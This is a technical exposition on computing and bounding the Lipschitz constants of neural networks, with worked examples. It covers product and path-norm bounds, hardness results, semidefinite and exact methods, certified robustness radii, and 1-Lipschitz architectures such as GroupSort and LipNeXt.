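Fixing the spectral norm of every weight matrix fixes the Lipschitz constant of every linear layer. The constant of the whole network can be much smaller than the product of the layers' constants, and computing it exactly is computationally hard. In practice, researchers compute upper bounds, which differ greatly in accuracy and in the computation they require.

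### The product bound

A ReLU network alternates linear layers, whose Lipschitz constants are the spectral norms $\lVert W_j\rVert$, with ReLUs, whose constant is 1. The rule for compositions then gives the product bound:

$$K\le\lVert W_D\rVert\,\lVert W_{D-1}\rVert\cdots\lVert W_1\rVert .$$

The bound does not depend on the biases. Each activation layer multiplies it by the activation's Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues give a constant of about 1.13 for GELU, so 20 GELU layers multiply the bound by about 11.5. For a convolution, the relevant norm is that of the whole linear map from input image to output image, not that of the array of kernel weights.

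The running example $f(x)=\sigma(2x_1)-\sigma(x_1-x_2)$ has the matrices

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

with spectral norms 2.288 and 1.414, so the product bound is 3.24. On its four cones the gradient is $(2\;\;0)$, $(1\;\;1)$, $(-1\;\;1)$ and $(0\;\;0)$. The longest of these has length 2, so the true constant is 2.

A full singular value decomposition of a large matrix is expensive, but the product bound needs only the largest singular value. Power iteration finds it by starting from a random unit vector $v$ and repeating

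$$v\leftarrow\frac{W^\top Wv}{\lVert W^\top Wv\rVert}.$$

This works because $v$ is a combination of the right singular vectors of $W$, and each multiplication by $W^\top W$ multiplies the component along the $i$-th singular vector by the square of the $i$-th singular value. The component with the largest singular value therefore soon dominates. The estimate of the spectral norm is $\lVert Wv\rVert$. For $W_1$, starting from $(1,0)$, the estimates are 2.2361, 2.2871 and 2.2882, and the exact value is 2.28825 to five decimal places. Each step requires only one multiplication by $W$ and one by $W^\top$, so the method works for a convolution without writing out its matrix.

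Because $v$ has length 1, $\lVert Wv\rVert$ never exceeds $\lVert W\rVert$. Power iteration therefore approaches the spectral norm from below, and stopping early gives an estimate slightly too small to be a guaranteed upper bound. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close.

### Why the product bound is loose

The Jacobian of a ReLU network is the product of its weight matrices, with the rows of inactive ReLUs set to zero. The product bound would be exact if some input activated the right ReLUs and each layer mapped the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Usually neither happens. If each layer of a 20-layer network loses a factor of 2 this way, the bound is too large by a factor of about a million. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu et al., 2026) cites earlier experiments in which the bound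 was too large by factors from about 100 to more than $10^{20}$.

They also prove that changing only the biases can change the Lipschitz constant. Take a network with one input and 100 hidden ReLUs, all with incoming weight 1. Half have outgoing weight 1 and half have outgoing weight $-1$. Both weight matrices have norm 10, so the product bound is 100 regardless of the biases. If every bias is 0, the two halves cancel, and the network outputs 0 everywhere. If the positive half has bias 1 instead, the network has slope 50 between $-1$ and $0$. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 0 in the first case and 50 in the second.

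### Residual connections and sums over paths

For a residual block $x+F(x)$ in which $F$ has constant $K$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert u+F(u)-v-F(v)\rVert\le(1+K)\,\lVert u-v\rVert .$$

The bound is exact for $F(x)=Kx$, but it does not account for cancellation between the two branches. The block $x-2\sigma(x)$ equals $-\lvert x\rvert$, so its constant is 1, while the bound is $1+2=3$. The excess compounds over many blocks. For fifty blocks, the bound is $1.1^{50}\approx117$ with $K=0.1$ and about $10^{15}$ with $K=1$.

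Multiplying out the bound for two blocks gives

$$(1+K_1)(1+K_2)=1+K_1+K_2+K_1K_2 .$$

Each term corresponds to one route from input to output. A route passes through both blocks, only one of them, or neither. Luo and colleagues prove the same rule for any network whose connections form a graph without cycles. Suppose each edge $e$ applies a function with Lipschitz constant $C_e$, and each node adds up what arrives. Then

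$$K\le\sum_{\text{paths }p}\;\prod_{e\in p}C_e,$$

where the sum runs over all paths from the input to the output. There is no need to list the paths. Give the input node the value 1, and give every later node the sum, over its incoming edges, of $C_e$ times the value at the edge's start. By induction, each value bounds the Lipschitz constant of the map from the input to that node, and the value at the output is the sum over paths.

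Many networks narrow to a single node between blocks, so one can also bound each block separately and multiply the results. Luo and colleagues describe this product as significantly tighter than the sum over paths, but that is true only if some of the blocks have a better bound than their own sum over paths. Otherwise the product equals the sum over all paths, as the formula for two residual blocks illustrates.

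### Bounds that do not change under rescaling

Multiplying the incoming weights of the example's first neuron by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 gives the network $\tfrac1{10}\sigma(20x_1)-\sigma(x_1-x_2)$, which is the same function. But the spectral norms are now 20.02 and 1.005, so the product bound rises from 3.24 to 20.1. Larger rescalings would raise it without limit.

One remedy is to choose the rescaling that minimises the bound. In the example, the best choice multiplies the first neuron's original incoming weights by $\sqrt{2/3}$. The bound falls to $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$, only slightly below 3.24. Kuang and colleagues tried this on a three-layer ReLU network of width 100, trained to classify MNIST digits. A standard optimiser took 31 seconds to lower the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94.

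Another remedy is to build the bound from path values (the products of the weights along each path), which rescaling cannot change. If every neuron is a node and every weight an edge, the sum over paths becomes the path norm, the sum of the absolute values of all the path values. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, prove that for a network with one output

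$$\lvert f(u)-f(v)\rvert\le\Big(\sum_p\lvert\text{value of }p\rvert\Big)\,\lVert u-v\rVert_\infty .$$

The theorem covers networks with biases, skip connections and pooling, but not attention. In a bias-free network without max pooling, one forward pass on a vector of ones computes the path norm if each weight is first replaced with its absolute value. The example network has path values 2, $-1$ and 1, so its path norm is 4, both before and after the rescaling. Its true Lipschitz constant for the $\ell_\infty$ input distance is 2.

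Gonon and colleagues compare the path norm with a different product, in which each layer's factor is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its weight matrix. The path norm never exceeds this product, and a suitable rescaling makes the two equal. The example's rescaling raises the product from 4 to 22. The ratio of the product to the path norm can be infinite. The network $0\cdot\sigma(1000x)+1000\,\sigma(0\cdot x)$ always outputs zero and has path norm 0, but the product is a million.

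The path norm can also give a worse bound than the product of spectral norms. For example, a 64-by-64 orthogonal matrix with entries $\pm\tfrac18$ has spectral norm 1, but each of its rows has absolute sum 8. A ReLU network that applies five such matrices in succession has a path norm of $8^5=32{,}768$ for each output. The product of spectral norms is 1, which guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt{64}=8$. Taking absolute values discards the cancellation between positive and negative weights, and this loss can also compound with depth.

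Path values can also bound the effect of changing the weights instead of the input. For a fixed input $x$ and two weight vectors $\theta$ and $\theta'$, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, prove that

$$\lVert f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta')\rVert_1\le\max(\lVert x\rVert_\infty,1)\,\sum_p\big\lvert\Phi_p(\theta)-\Phi_p(\theta')\big\rvert,$$

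where $\Phi_p$ is the value of path $p$. The sum is called the path metric. For example, deleting the weight from $x_1$ to the second neuron changes one path value from $-1$ to 0, so the path metric is 1. At $(3,1)$ the output changes from 4 to 6, and the bound allows a change of up to 3.

The theorem requires each weight to have the same sign in both networks, or to be zero in one of them. Without this condition it would be false, since different functions such as $\sigma(2x_1)$ and $-\sigma(-2x_1)$ can have the same path values. Deleting weights or rounding them towards zero never violates the condition.

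Gonon and colleagues used the path metric to decide which weights to delete from a ResNet-18 image classifier. When they removed between 10% and 80% of the weights and retrained the network, its accuracy matched that of the usual method, which deletes the smallest weights. Randomly rescaling the trained network changed which weights the usual method deleted and caused large drops in accuracy, but it did not affect the path-based choice.

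### Why computing the constant exactly is hard

The gradient of the two-layer network $\sum_h\sigma(w_h^\top x)$ at $x$ is the sum of the vectors $w_h$ whose neurons are active. The network's Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that can be formed by summing a subset of the $w_h$. To prove this, let $s$ be that longest sum, ignoring any zero vectors. Adding a vector outside the subset with $w_h^\top s\ge0$, or removing one inside it with $w_h^\top s\le0$, would make the sum longer, so neither kind of vector exists. The neurons active at the input $s$ are therefore exactly those in the subset, and the gradient there is $s$.

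With $n$ neurons there are $2^n$ subsets to choose from. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard. If a polynomial-time algorithm for it existed, every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time could also be solved in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends the hardness result to every $\ell_p$ norm.

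An approximate answer is also hard to guarantee. Jordan and Dimakis prove this with a reduction from maximum independent set, the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two joined by an edge. They build a network with one input and one final-layer ReLU for each vertex. A vertex's ReLU is active only if its own input is close to 1 or above and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to $-1$ or below. Two neighbouring vertices cannot both have active ReLUs, so the vertices with active ReLUs form an independent set. The output weights make each active ReLU add exactly 1 to the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. The largest gradient norm, which is the Lipschitz constant for the $\ell_\infty$ input distance, therefore equals the size of the largest independent set.

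They prove that, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with $d$ inputs to within a factor of $d^{1-c}$, for any constant $c>0$. When $c$ is small, this factor is nearly as large as $d$, so the theorem rules out any useful guarantee from a polynomial-time algorithm.

ETH, the hypothesis that 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some $c>0$, is now known to be false. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with $n$ variables can be made true. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that runs in time about $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, with a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, also formalised in Lean.

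As stated, then, Jordan and Dimakis's theorem relies on a false assumption. Its conclusion still holds if P ≠ NP, which is a weaker assumption than ETH and remains open, because the reduction from independent sets does not use ETH and approximating the largest independent set to within $d^{1-c}$ is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues accordingly cite the theorem as an NP-hardness result.

A network with $\ell$ layers, $d$ inputs and at most $n$ neurons per hidden layer has at most on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ linear regions, so one can compute its Lipschitz constant by checking every region. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Froese and colleagues showed that the running time of this approach is essentially optimal. They also proved that the problem is W[1]-hard, which makes it unlikely that any algorithm runs in time polynomial in the network's size apart from a factor that depends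 only on $d$.

| Result | Assumption it needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm for the exact constant | P ≠ NP | stands |
| No polynomial-time approximation within $d^{1-c}$ ($\ell_1$, $\ell_\infty$) | P ≠ NP (published with ETH) | stands |
| No algorithm with time $g(d)$ times a polynomial in the network's size | FPT ≠ W[1] | stands, but ETH no longer supports the assumption |
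| Time of at least $n^{\Omega(d)}$ for a fixed number of layers | ETH | unsupported |

The claim in the last row may still be true, because refuting ETH does not make its consequences false, as Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The new algorithm also does not speed up NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. It therefore does not automatically give a faster algorithm for Lipschitz constants.

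### Semidefinite bounds

The hardness results concern the worst case, and they leave room for bounds that are much tighter than the product bound on many networks. The best-known method is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. It uses a property of the ReLU that the product bound omits. If a ReLU's input changes by $p$ and its output by $a$, the product bound uses only $\lvert a\rvert\le\lvert p\rvert$. But the ReLU never decreases, so $a$ also has the same sign as $p$ or is zero. The two facts together are equivalent to

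$$a\,(p-a)\ge0 .$$

In the running example, let the input change by $(h_1,h_2)$ and the outputs of the two ReLUs by $a_1$ and $a_2$. The network's output changes by $a_1-a_2$. LipSDP looks for non-negative multipliers $t_1$ and $t_2$ and the smallest $K$ such that

$$(a_1-a_2)^2+2t_1a_1(2h_1-a_1)+2t_2a_2(h_1-h_2-a_2)\le K^2(h_1^2+h_2^2)$$

for all real values of $h_1,h_2,a_1,a_2$. The terms with multipliers are never negative for the actual network, so the inequality implies that $f$ is $K$-Lipschitz. With $t_1=1$, $t_2=2$ and $K=2$, the right-hand side minus the left-hand side is

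$$(2h_1-a_1-a_2)^2+(2h_2+a_2)^2+a_2^2,$$

which is never negative. LipSDP therefore gives a bound of 2 for the example, which is exact.

Rescaling the product bound could not have achieved this. A rescaled product bound remains valid if each ReLU's slope is replaced by any number between $-1$ and 1. Slopes of 1 and $-1$ would give the example a gradient of $(3\;\;{-1})$, whose length is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, so this is the lowest bound that rescaling can give.

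For larger networks, the required inequality is the condition that a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the best multipliers is then a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. With one multiplier per neuron, rescaling the neurons does not affect the bound, because the multipliers can compensate. Using one multiplier per layer takes less computation, but rescaling the neurons can then change the bound.

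The matrix covers all the layers at once, so the program becomes slow to solve for large networks. ECLipsE splits the constraint into smaller ones, one per layer, and works from the input to the output. On the MNIST network above, Kuang and colleagues obtained a bound of 17.88 with ECLipsE in 4 minutes 46 seconds, and expected LipSDP to take several times longer. Rescaling the product bound achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. For some other networks, such as those trained with an adaptive optimiser, the rescaled product bound and the semidefinite bounds were almost equal. The true constant of the MNIST network is unknown, so the gap between it and 17.88 is also unknown.

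These semidefinite methods also ignore biases, so their bounds must hold for the worst possible biases. For the network of 100 cancelling ReLUs, they must return a bound of at least 50, even when the biases are all zero and the true constant is 0.

### Local and exact methods

Biases affect local bounds because they help determine which ReLUs can switch within a region. Bound propagation starts with the range of each network input and computes a range for the input of every ReLU, layer by layer. A ReLU whose range is entirely positive or entirely negative cannot switch, so its slope is known.

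In the running example, consider the box of inputs within 0.5 of $(3,1)$ in each coordinate, where $2x_1$ is between 5 and 7 and $x_1-x_2$ is between 1 and 3. Both ReLUs are always active, so the gradient is always $(1\;\;1)$ and the local constant is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, well below the global value of 2. If the box instead extends 2 in each direction from $(3,1)$, $x_1-x_2$ ranges from $-2$ to 6 and the second ReLU can switch. The first component of the gradient is then between 1 and 2, and the second is between 0 and 1. Combining the largest values gives a bound of $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, but no input has both at once, and the true local constant is 2. As the region grows, more ReLUs can switch and the intervals become less informative.

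Semidefinite programming can also bound the local Lipschitz constant around a chosen input. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, add constraints that describe the ReLU more accurately and derive a test that can confirm the resulting bound is exact. Their programs are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first construct a smaller network that computes the same function near the chosen input.

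Jordan and Dimakis compute the local constant exactly with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has a variable that is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is not. The constraints describe the calculation of the output and the gradient, and the objective is the norm of the gradient. Solving the program takes exponential time in the worst case, but the solver can stop early and still return a valid upper bound. Allowing the 0–1 variables to take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into a linear program, which is quick to solve and also gives an upper bound.

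### Upper bounds and sampled lower bounds

The norm of the Jacobian at any single input is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Trying many inputs, or searching for a large norm by gradient ascent, can raise this bound but cannot rule out a larger value. In the running example, the gradient has norm 2 on only an eighth of all directions, those with $x_2>x_1>0$. Ten random inputs all fall outside this cone 26% of the time, and the largest norm found is then at most 1.41. A robustness guarantee needs an upper bound, though a lower bound helps check how loose that upper bound might be.

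Jordan and Dimakis had exact values, so they could measure the errors of both kinds of estimate. The table gives the average error relative to the exact local constant. The first network has three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and distinguishes the digits 1 and 7. Its region is a box extending 0.1 in each direction. The second network has 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 to 30 ReLUs, and was trained on synthetic data. Its region is the whole unit cube.

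| Method | Type of estimate | Digits: error | Digits: time | Synthetic: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% |
| CLEVER | no guarantee | −37% | 21 s | +28% |
| Mixed-integer program | exact | 0% | 69 s | 0% |
| Linear program | upper bound | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% |
| FastLip (bound propagation) | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | 21 s | +39% |
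| Product bound | upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

The product bound was 5.4 times the sampled lower bound for the digits and 16 times for the synthetic data. Most of this gap came from the upper bound being loose. For the digits, the exact constant was 1.7 times the sampled value, and the product bound was 3.1 times the exact constant. These networks are tiny, so the ratios may be very different in large ones.

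The ranking of the upper bounds depends on the region. Bound propagation and the linear program did better than LipSDP on the small box and much worse on the unit cube, as expected of local methods. LipSDP and the product bound are global and Euclidean, so part of their error here comes from covering a larger domain and converting between norms. CLEVER uses extreme-value statistics to extrapolate from sampled gradients. Its estimate was too low in one case and too high in the other, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

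Loose bounds can also make comparisons between networks misleading. Jordan and Dimakis found that the absolute errors of the estimates grew during training on a synthetic dataset. Their exact method showed that the constant itself also rose during training, and that it was larger with an $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights than without one. Training on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes, was the most effective way to keep the constant low.

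### Training a network to make the product bound tight

The product bound is loose for arbitrary weights, but training can find weights that make it tighter. Suppose two linear layers without activations have the matrices $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$. Their product is the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product bound is 10. Two identity matrices would compute the same function with a bound of 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for any chain of square matrices whose product is the identity, the bound equals 1 exactly when every matrix stretches all directions equally. Adding the product bound to the training loss should therefore push a network towards weights that compute the same function without stretching that other layers cancel.

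They also replace the ReLU with an activation that outputs two numbers for each input $z$:

$$z\mapsto\big(\lambda\cos(z/\lambda),\;\lambda\sin(z/\lambda)\big),$$

where $\lambda>0$ is trained. Its derivative is $(-\sin(z/\lambda),\,\cos(z/\lambda))$, which always has length 1. Unlike a ReLU, it is never flat, so an inactive neuron cannot make the bound loose. Changing $\lambda$ changes the function but not the bound.

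This activation also makes hidden-layer biases unnecessary, since $\sin(x+b)=\sin b\cos x+\cos b\sin x$. The bias becomes part of the weights, so their spectral norm can reflect cancellation. For example, $\sin x+\sin(x+\pi)$ is zero everywhere, but its product bound is 2 when it is written as a network with biases. When it is written in terms of $\cos x$ and $\sin x$, both coefficients are zero, so the bound is also zero.

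To train a network with a product bound $\hat K$ of at most $K^*$, Kuang and colleagues minimise the loss plus $\mu\hat K$ and periodically multiply $\mu$ by $\hat K/K^*$, so $\mu$ grows while $\hat K$ is above $K^*$ and shrinks while it is below. They compared this method with several architectures that satisfy a Lipschitz bound by construction. These include Sandwich, which builds the LipSDP constraint into its weights, and the convex potential layer, a residual block of the form $x-\tfrac{2}{\lVert W\rVert^2}W\sigma(W^\top x+b)$ that is always 1-Lipschitz. The table shows the training loss on MNIST for three of the ten bounds they tried.

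| Method | $K^*=10$ | $K^*=27.8$ | $K^*=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | $4.4\times10^{-4}$ | $4.9\times10^{-6}$ | $2.1\times10^{-8}$ |
| Convex potential layers | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ |
| ReLU with penalty | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ | $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ |
| Cosine and sine with penalty | $5.5\times10^{-4}$ | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ | $8.4\times10^{-9}$ |

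The new method had the lowest loss at seven of the ten bounds, and convex potential layers had the lowest at the three strictest. With the penalty alone, an ordinary ReLU network had a lower loss than Sandwich at the loosest bound. The activation mattered more under strict bounds, reducing the loss by a factor of six at $K^*=10$. Classification accuracy varied little, with every method scoring between 98.05% and 98.79% on the test set at every bound.

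A second experiment used autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Each network was constrained to be 1-Lipschitz in a norm learned during training. The new method's reconstruction error on the training images was 12–24% lower than that of principal component analysis (PCA), the best affine method. The other Lipschitz-constrained networks did about as well as PCA or worse. A network that reconstructed a continuous family of images perfectly would need a constant of at least 1, so a small error under a certified bound of 1 suggests that the bound is close to the true constant. The evidence is indirect, because these comparisons measure the loss at a given bound rather than the distance between the bound and the true constant.

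## Robustness and generalisation guarantees from margins and Lipschitz constants

Dividing a classifier's margin by an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant gives, up to a constant factor, a distance that an input can move without changing the predicted class. The inverse of this ratio appears in bounds on a classifier's error on new data.

### The certified radius

Let $F(x)$ be the vector of class scores, and let $q(x)$ be the predicted class's score minus the highest score among the others. If the prediction is correct, $q(x)$ is the margin. Suppose $F$ is $K$-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, and let $i$ be the predicted class and $j$ any other class. The difference $F_i-F_j$ is the inner product of $F$ with a vector that has $1$ in position $i$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length $\sqrt2$, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes the difference by at most $\sqrt2K\lVert\delta\rVert$.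 The difference is at least $q(x)$ to begin with, so it stays positive whenever

$$\lVert\delta\rVert<\frac{q(x)}{\sqrt2\,K}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius of $x$. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and used it to certify image classifiers. Once $K$ is known, computing a certificate takes one forward pass.

For example, the two-class version of the running example has the scores $\sigma(2x_1)-\sigma(x_1-x_2)$ and $\sigma(x_1-x_2)$. At $(3,1)$ these are 4 and 2, so $q=2$. The largest spectral norm of the Jacobian on the four cones is 2, so the certified radius is $2/(2\sqrt2)\approx0.71$. The product bound of 3.70 would give a radius of only 0.38. The nearest input at which the prediction changes is $(3,0)$, at distance 1. Within distance 1 of $(3,1)$, both ReLUs are active and the difference between the scores is $2x_2$, which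 has Lipschitz constant 2. Dividing $q$ by this local constant gives a radius of 1, which is the exact distance.

This classifier has no biases, so doubling the input doubles the margin and leaves $K$ unchanged. The certified radius therefore doubles too, as does the true distance to the decision boundary.

If inputs and scores are both measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the factor $\sqrt2$ becomes 2, because one score can fall by $K\lVert\delta\rVert$ while another rises by the same amount. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) gives this factor as $\tfrac12$, which is too small. For example, the scores $(x,-x)$ have $K=1$ and a margin of 2 at $x=1$, so the condition with $\tfrac12$ would certify perturbations of size up to 4, although a perturbation of size 1 can produce a tie.

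### Why a small Lipschitz constant proves nothing by itself

Dividing all the scores by 10 divides both $K$ and every margin by 10, so the predictions and the certified radii stay the same. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out that any network with a finite constant $K$ becomes 1-Lipschitz if one divides its scores by $K$, but keeps all its adversarial examples.

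A large margin is equally uninformative without $K$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) compares two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24.

For ordinary networks, the usual obstacle to a useful certificate is a loose bound on $K$. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this on a small digit classifier. Replacing their upper bound with the largest gradient they could find anywhere would have enlarged the certified radius by a factor of 39.9. Using gradients found near each image would have enlarged it by a further factor of 1.13, and the smallest adversarial perturbation they found was 1.82 times larger still. A tighter bound would therefore greatly enlarge the certified radius, but it would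 not change the distance from the data to the decision boundary.

Tsuzuku and colleagues train for a target radius $c$ by adding $\sqrt2\,c\hat K$ to every score except that of the correct class before computing the loss, where $\hat K$ is the current bound. The correct class's original score must then exceed the others by enough to certify the radius $c$. Scaling up all the scores does not help meet this requirement, because $\hat K$ grows with them.

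### Spectral normalisation and orthogonal layers

Most later work fixes $K$ at 1 by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, and trains for large margins. The simplest way to make a layer 1-Lipschitz is spectral normalisation, which replaces each matrix $W$ with $W/\lVert W\rVert$ and estimates the norm by power iteration.

Spectral normalisation controls only the largest singular value. It turns $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$ into $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.25)$, and ten such layers in a row shrink the second coordinate by a factor of about a million. A difference between two classes along that coordinate would produce almost no margin.

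An orthogonal matrix has $W^\top W=I$, so all its singular values are 1 and it preserves the length of every vector. Gradient descent would normally destroy this property, so the matrix has to be built from unconstrained parameters or corrected during training. Luo and colleagues describe three constructions:

| Construction | Formula | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $\exp(A)$, with $A=\theta-\theta^\top$ | needs an infinite series |
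| Cayley | $(I+\tfrac12A)(I-\tfrac12A)^{-1}$ | needs an inverse, and cannot produce the eigenvalue $-1$ |
| Björck | repeat $W\leftarrow W\big(I+\tfrac12(I-W^\top W)\big)$ | approximate after finitely many steps |

The matrix $\exp(A)$ is orthogonal because $A^\top=-A$, which gives $\exp(A)^\top\exp(A)=\exp(-A)\exp(A)=I$. In two dimensions, the exponential produces the rotations. Each Björck step changes a singular value $s$ to $s(3-s^2)/2$, so a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Anil and colleagues used two or three steps per forward pass during training and at least 15 at the end, when the constraint had to hold tightly.

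### GroupSort and the loss of gradient norm

Orthogonal matrices preserve length, but a ReLU discards negative values. Anil and colleagues show that this severely limits a plain chain of norm-constrained layers. If such a network has one output and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is a linear function plus a constant.

This is because backpropagation multiplies the gradient at each layer by a matrix of spectral norm at most 1 and by ReLU slopes of 0 or 1, so its length can never increase. For the final length to be 1, every step must preserve it. An inactive ReLU sets its component of the gradient to zero, which preserves the length only if that component was already zero. When the input crosses a boundary where only that ReLU switches, the later layers keep their states, so the same gradient component arrives on both sides. It is therefore zero on the active side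 as well, and switching the ReLU does not change the network's gradient. The gradient is the same in all neighbouring regions, so it is constant.

The absolute value $\lvert x\rvert$ has slope 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at zero, but it is not linear, so no such network can represent it. The obvious construction, $\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)$, uses two matrices of norm $\sqrt2$, and normalising both reduces the output to $\tfrac12\lvert x\rvert$.

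Anil and colleagues' remedy is GroupSort, an activation that divides the neurons into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and turns $(3,5)$ into $(5,3)$. GroupSort's Jacobian is always a permutation matrix, so it preserves the length of every gradient. GroupSort is also 1-homogeneous, because multiplying numbers by $a>0$ does not change their order. A network with MaxMin can represent the absolute value exactly. An orthonormal first layer maps $x$ to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, MaxMin gives $(\lvert x\rvert,-\lvert x\rvert)/\sqrt2$, and the output weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ turn this into $\lvert x\rvert$.

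The difference is large in practice. In one test, Anil and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks to make their average output differ as much as possible between two sets of points. The best possible function was a cone of slope 1, which gave a difference of 1. In 512 dimensions with seven layers, ReLU networks reached 0.49, MaxMin networks 0.88 and networks that sorted whole layers 1.00. In another test, they allowed a digit classifier a Lipschitz constant of up to 10. The ReLU network reached only about 8, and in the worst case about 10% of its neurons were active on every input and so acted linearly.

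Anil and colleagues also prove that GroupSort networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region. Their proof limits the sum of absolute weights in each row of the weight matrices after the first layer, and they left open whether the result holds when spectral norms are limited instead.

ReLU is also usable. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output. In the block $x-2\sigma(x)=-\lvert x\rvert$, for example, the residual connection supplies a slope of 1 where the ReLU is inactive and has slope 0.

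### Whether Lipschitz constraints cost accuracy

Béthune and colleagues argue that requiring a classifier to be 1-Lipschitz limits the slope of its scores but not the shape of its decision boundary. For two classes, the signed distance from $x$ to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is 1-Lipschitz and classifies every point correctly, however intricate the boundary. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so such networks can fit very irregular data. They were responding to critics who blamed limited expressive power for the fact that 1-Lipschitz classifiers have usually been less accurate than ordinary ones.

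They attribute the lower accuracy to the loss. For labels $y=\pm1$, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-\tau yf(x)})$, where $\tau$ is a constant that they call the temperature. Software normally sets $\tau=1$. An ordinary network can make up for a small $\tau$ by enlarging its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot.

Suppose a correctly classified example has $yf(x)=0.1$ and a misclassified one has $yf(x)=-0.1$. With $\tau=1$, the loss weights the two examples by 0.475 and 0.525, so training hardly distinguishes between them and mostly raises the average margin. With $\tau=100$, the weights are 0.00005 and 0.99995, so training concentrates on the misclassified example. After tuning the loss, Béthune and colleagues obtained 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network. Raising $\tau$ improved accuracy but reduced robustness.

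Fixing $K=1$ does not limit expressive power or reduce accuracy, because the scores can always be rescaled to satisfy it. Requiring a large certified radius can reduce accuracy, however, because no classifier can correctly classify two images of different classes that are less than $r$ apart and certify a radius $r$ at both.

Limited training data also seems to lower certified accuracy. Prach (2025), in *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks*, designed a provably more expressive activation than MaxMin and found that it barely improved certified accuracy. The amount of training data mattered much more. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raises certified accuracy by about 5%. Prach also trained ordinary classifiers using only the directions in which the images vary very little, and they were still very accurate. Ordinary networks can therefore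 rely on faint patterns that a robust network cannot use, because a small perturbation would erase them.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Certified accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of $36/255\approx0.14$ allows a change of 36 brightness levels in one colour value of one pixel, or about two-thirds of a level in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

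*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best published results for 1-Lipschitz networks. Its optimiser multiplies each orthogonal matrix by the exponential of a small antisymmetric matrix, so the weights stay orthogonal without a separate construction in every forward pass. It approximates the exponential with a few terms of its series and removes the accumulated error once per epoch.

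LipNeXt also contains no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to $1$ or $-1$. Such a convolution shifts the image and perhaps changes its sign. Each LipNeXt block therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel, and then applies the inverse matrix. The activation takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged.

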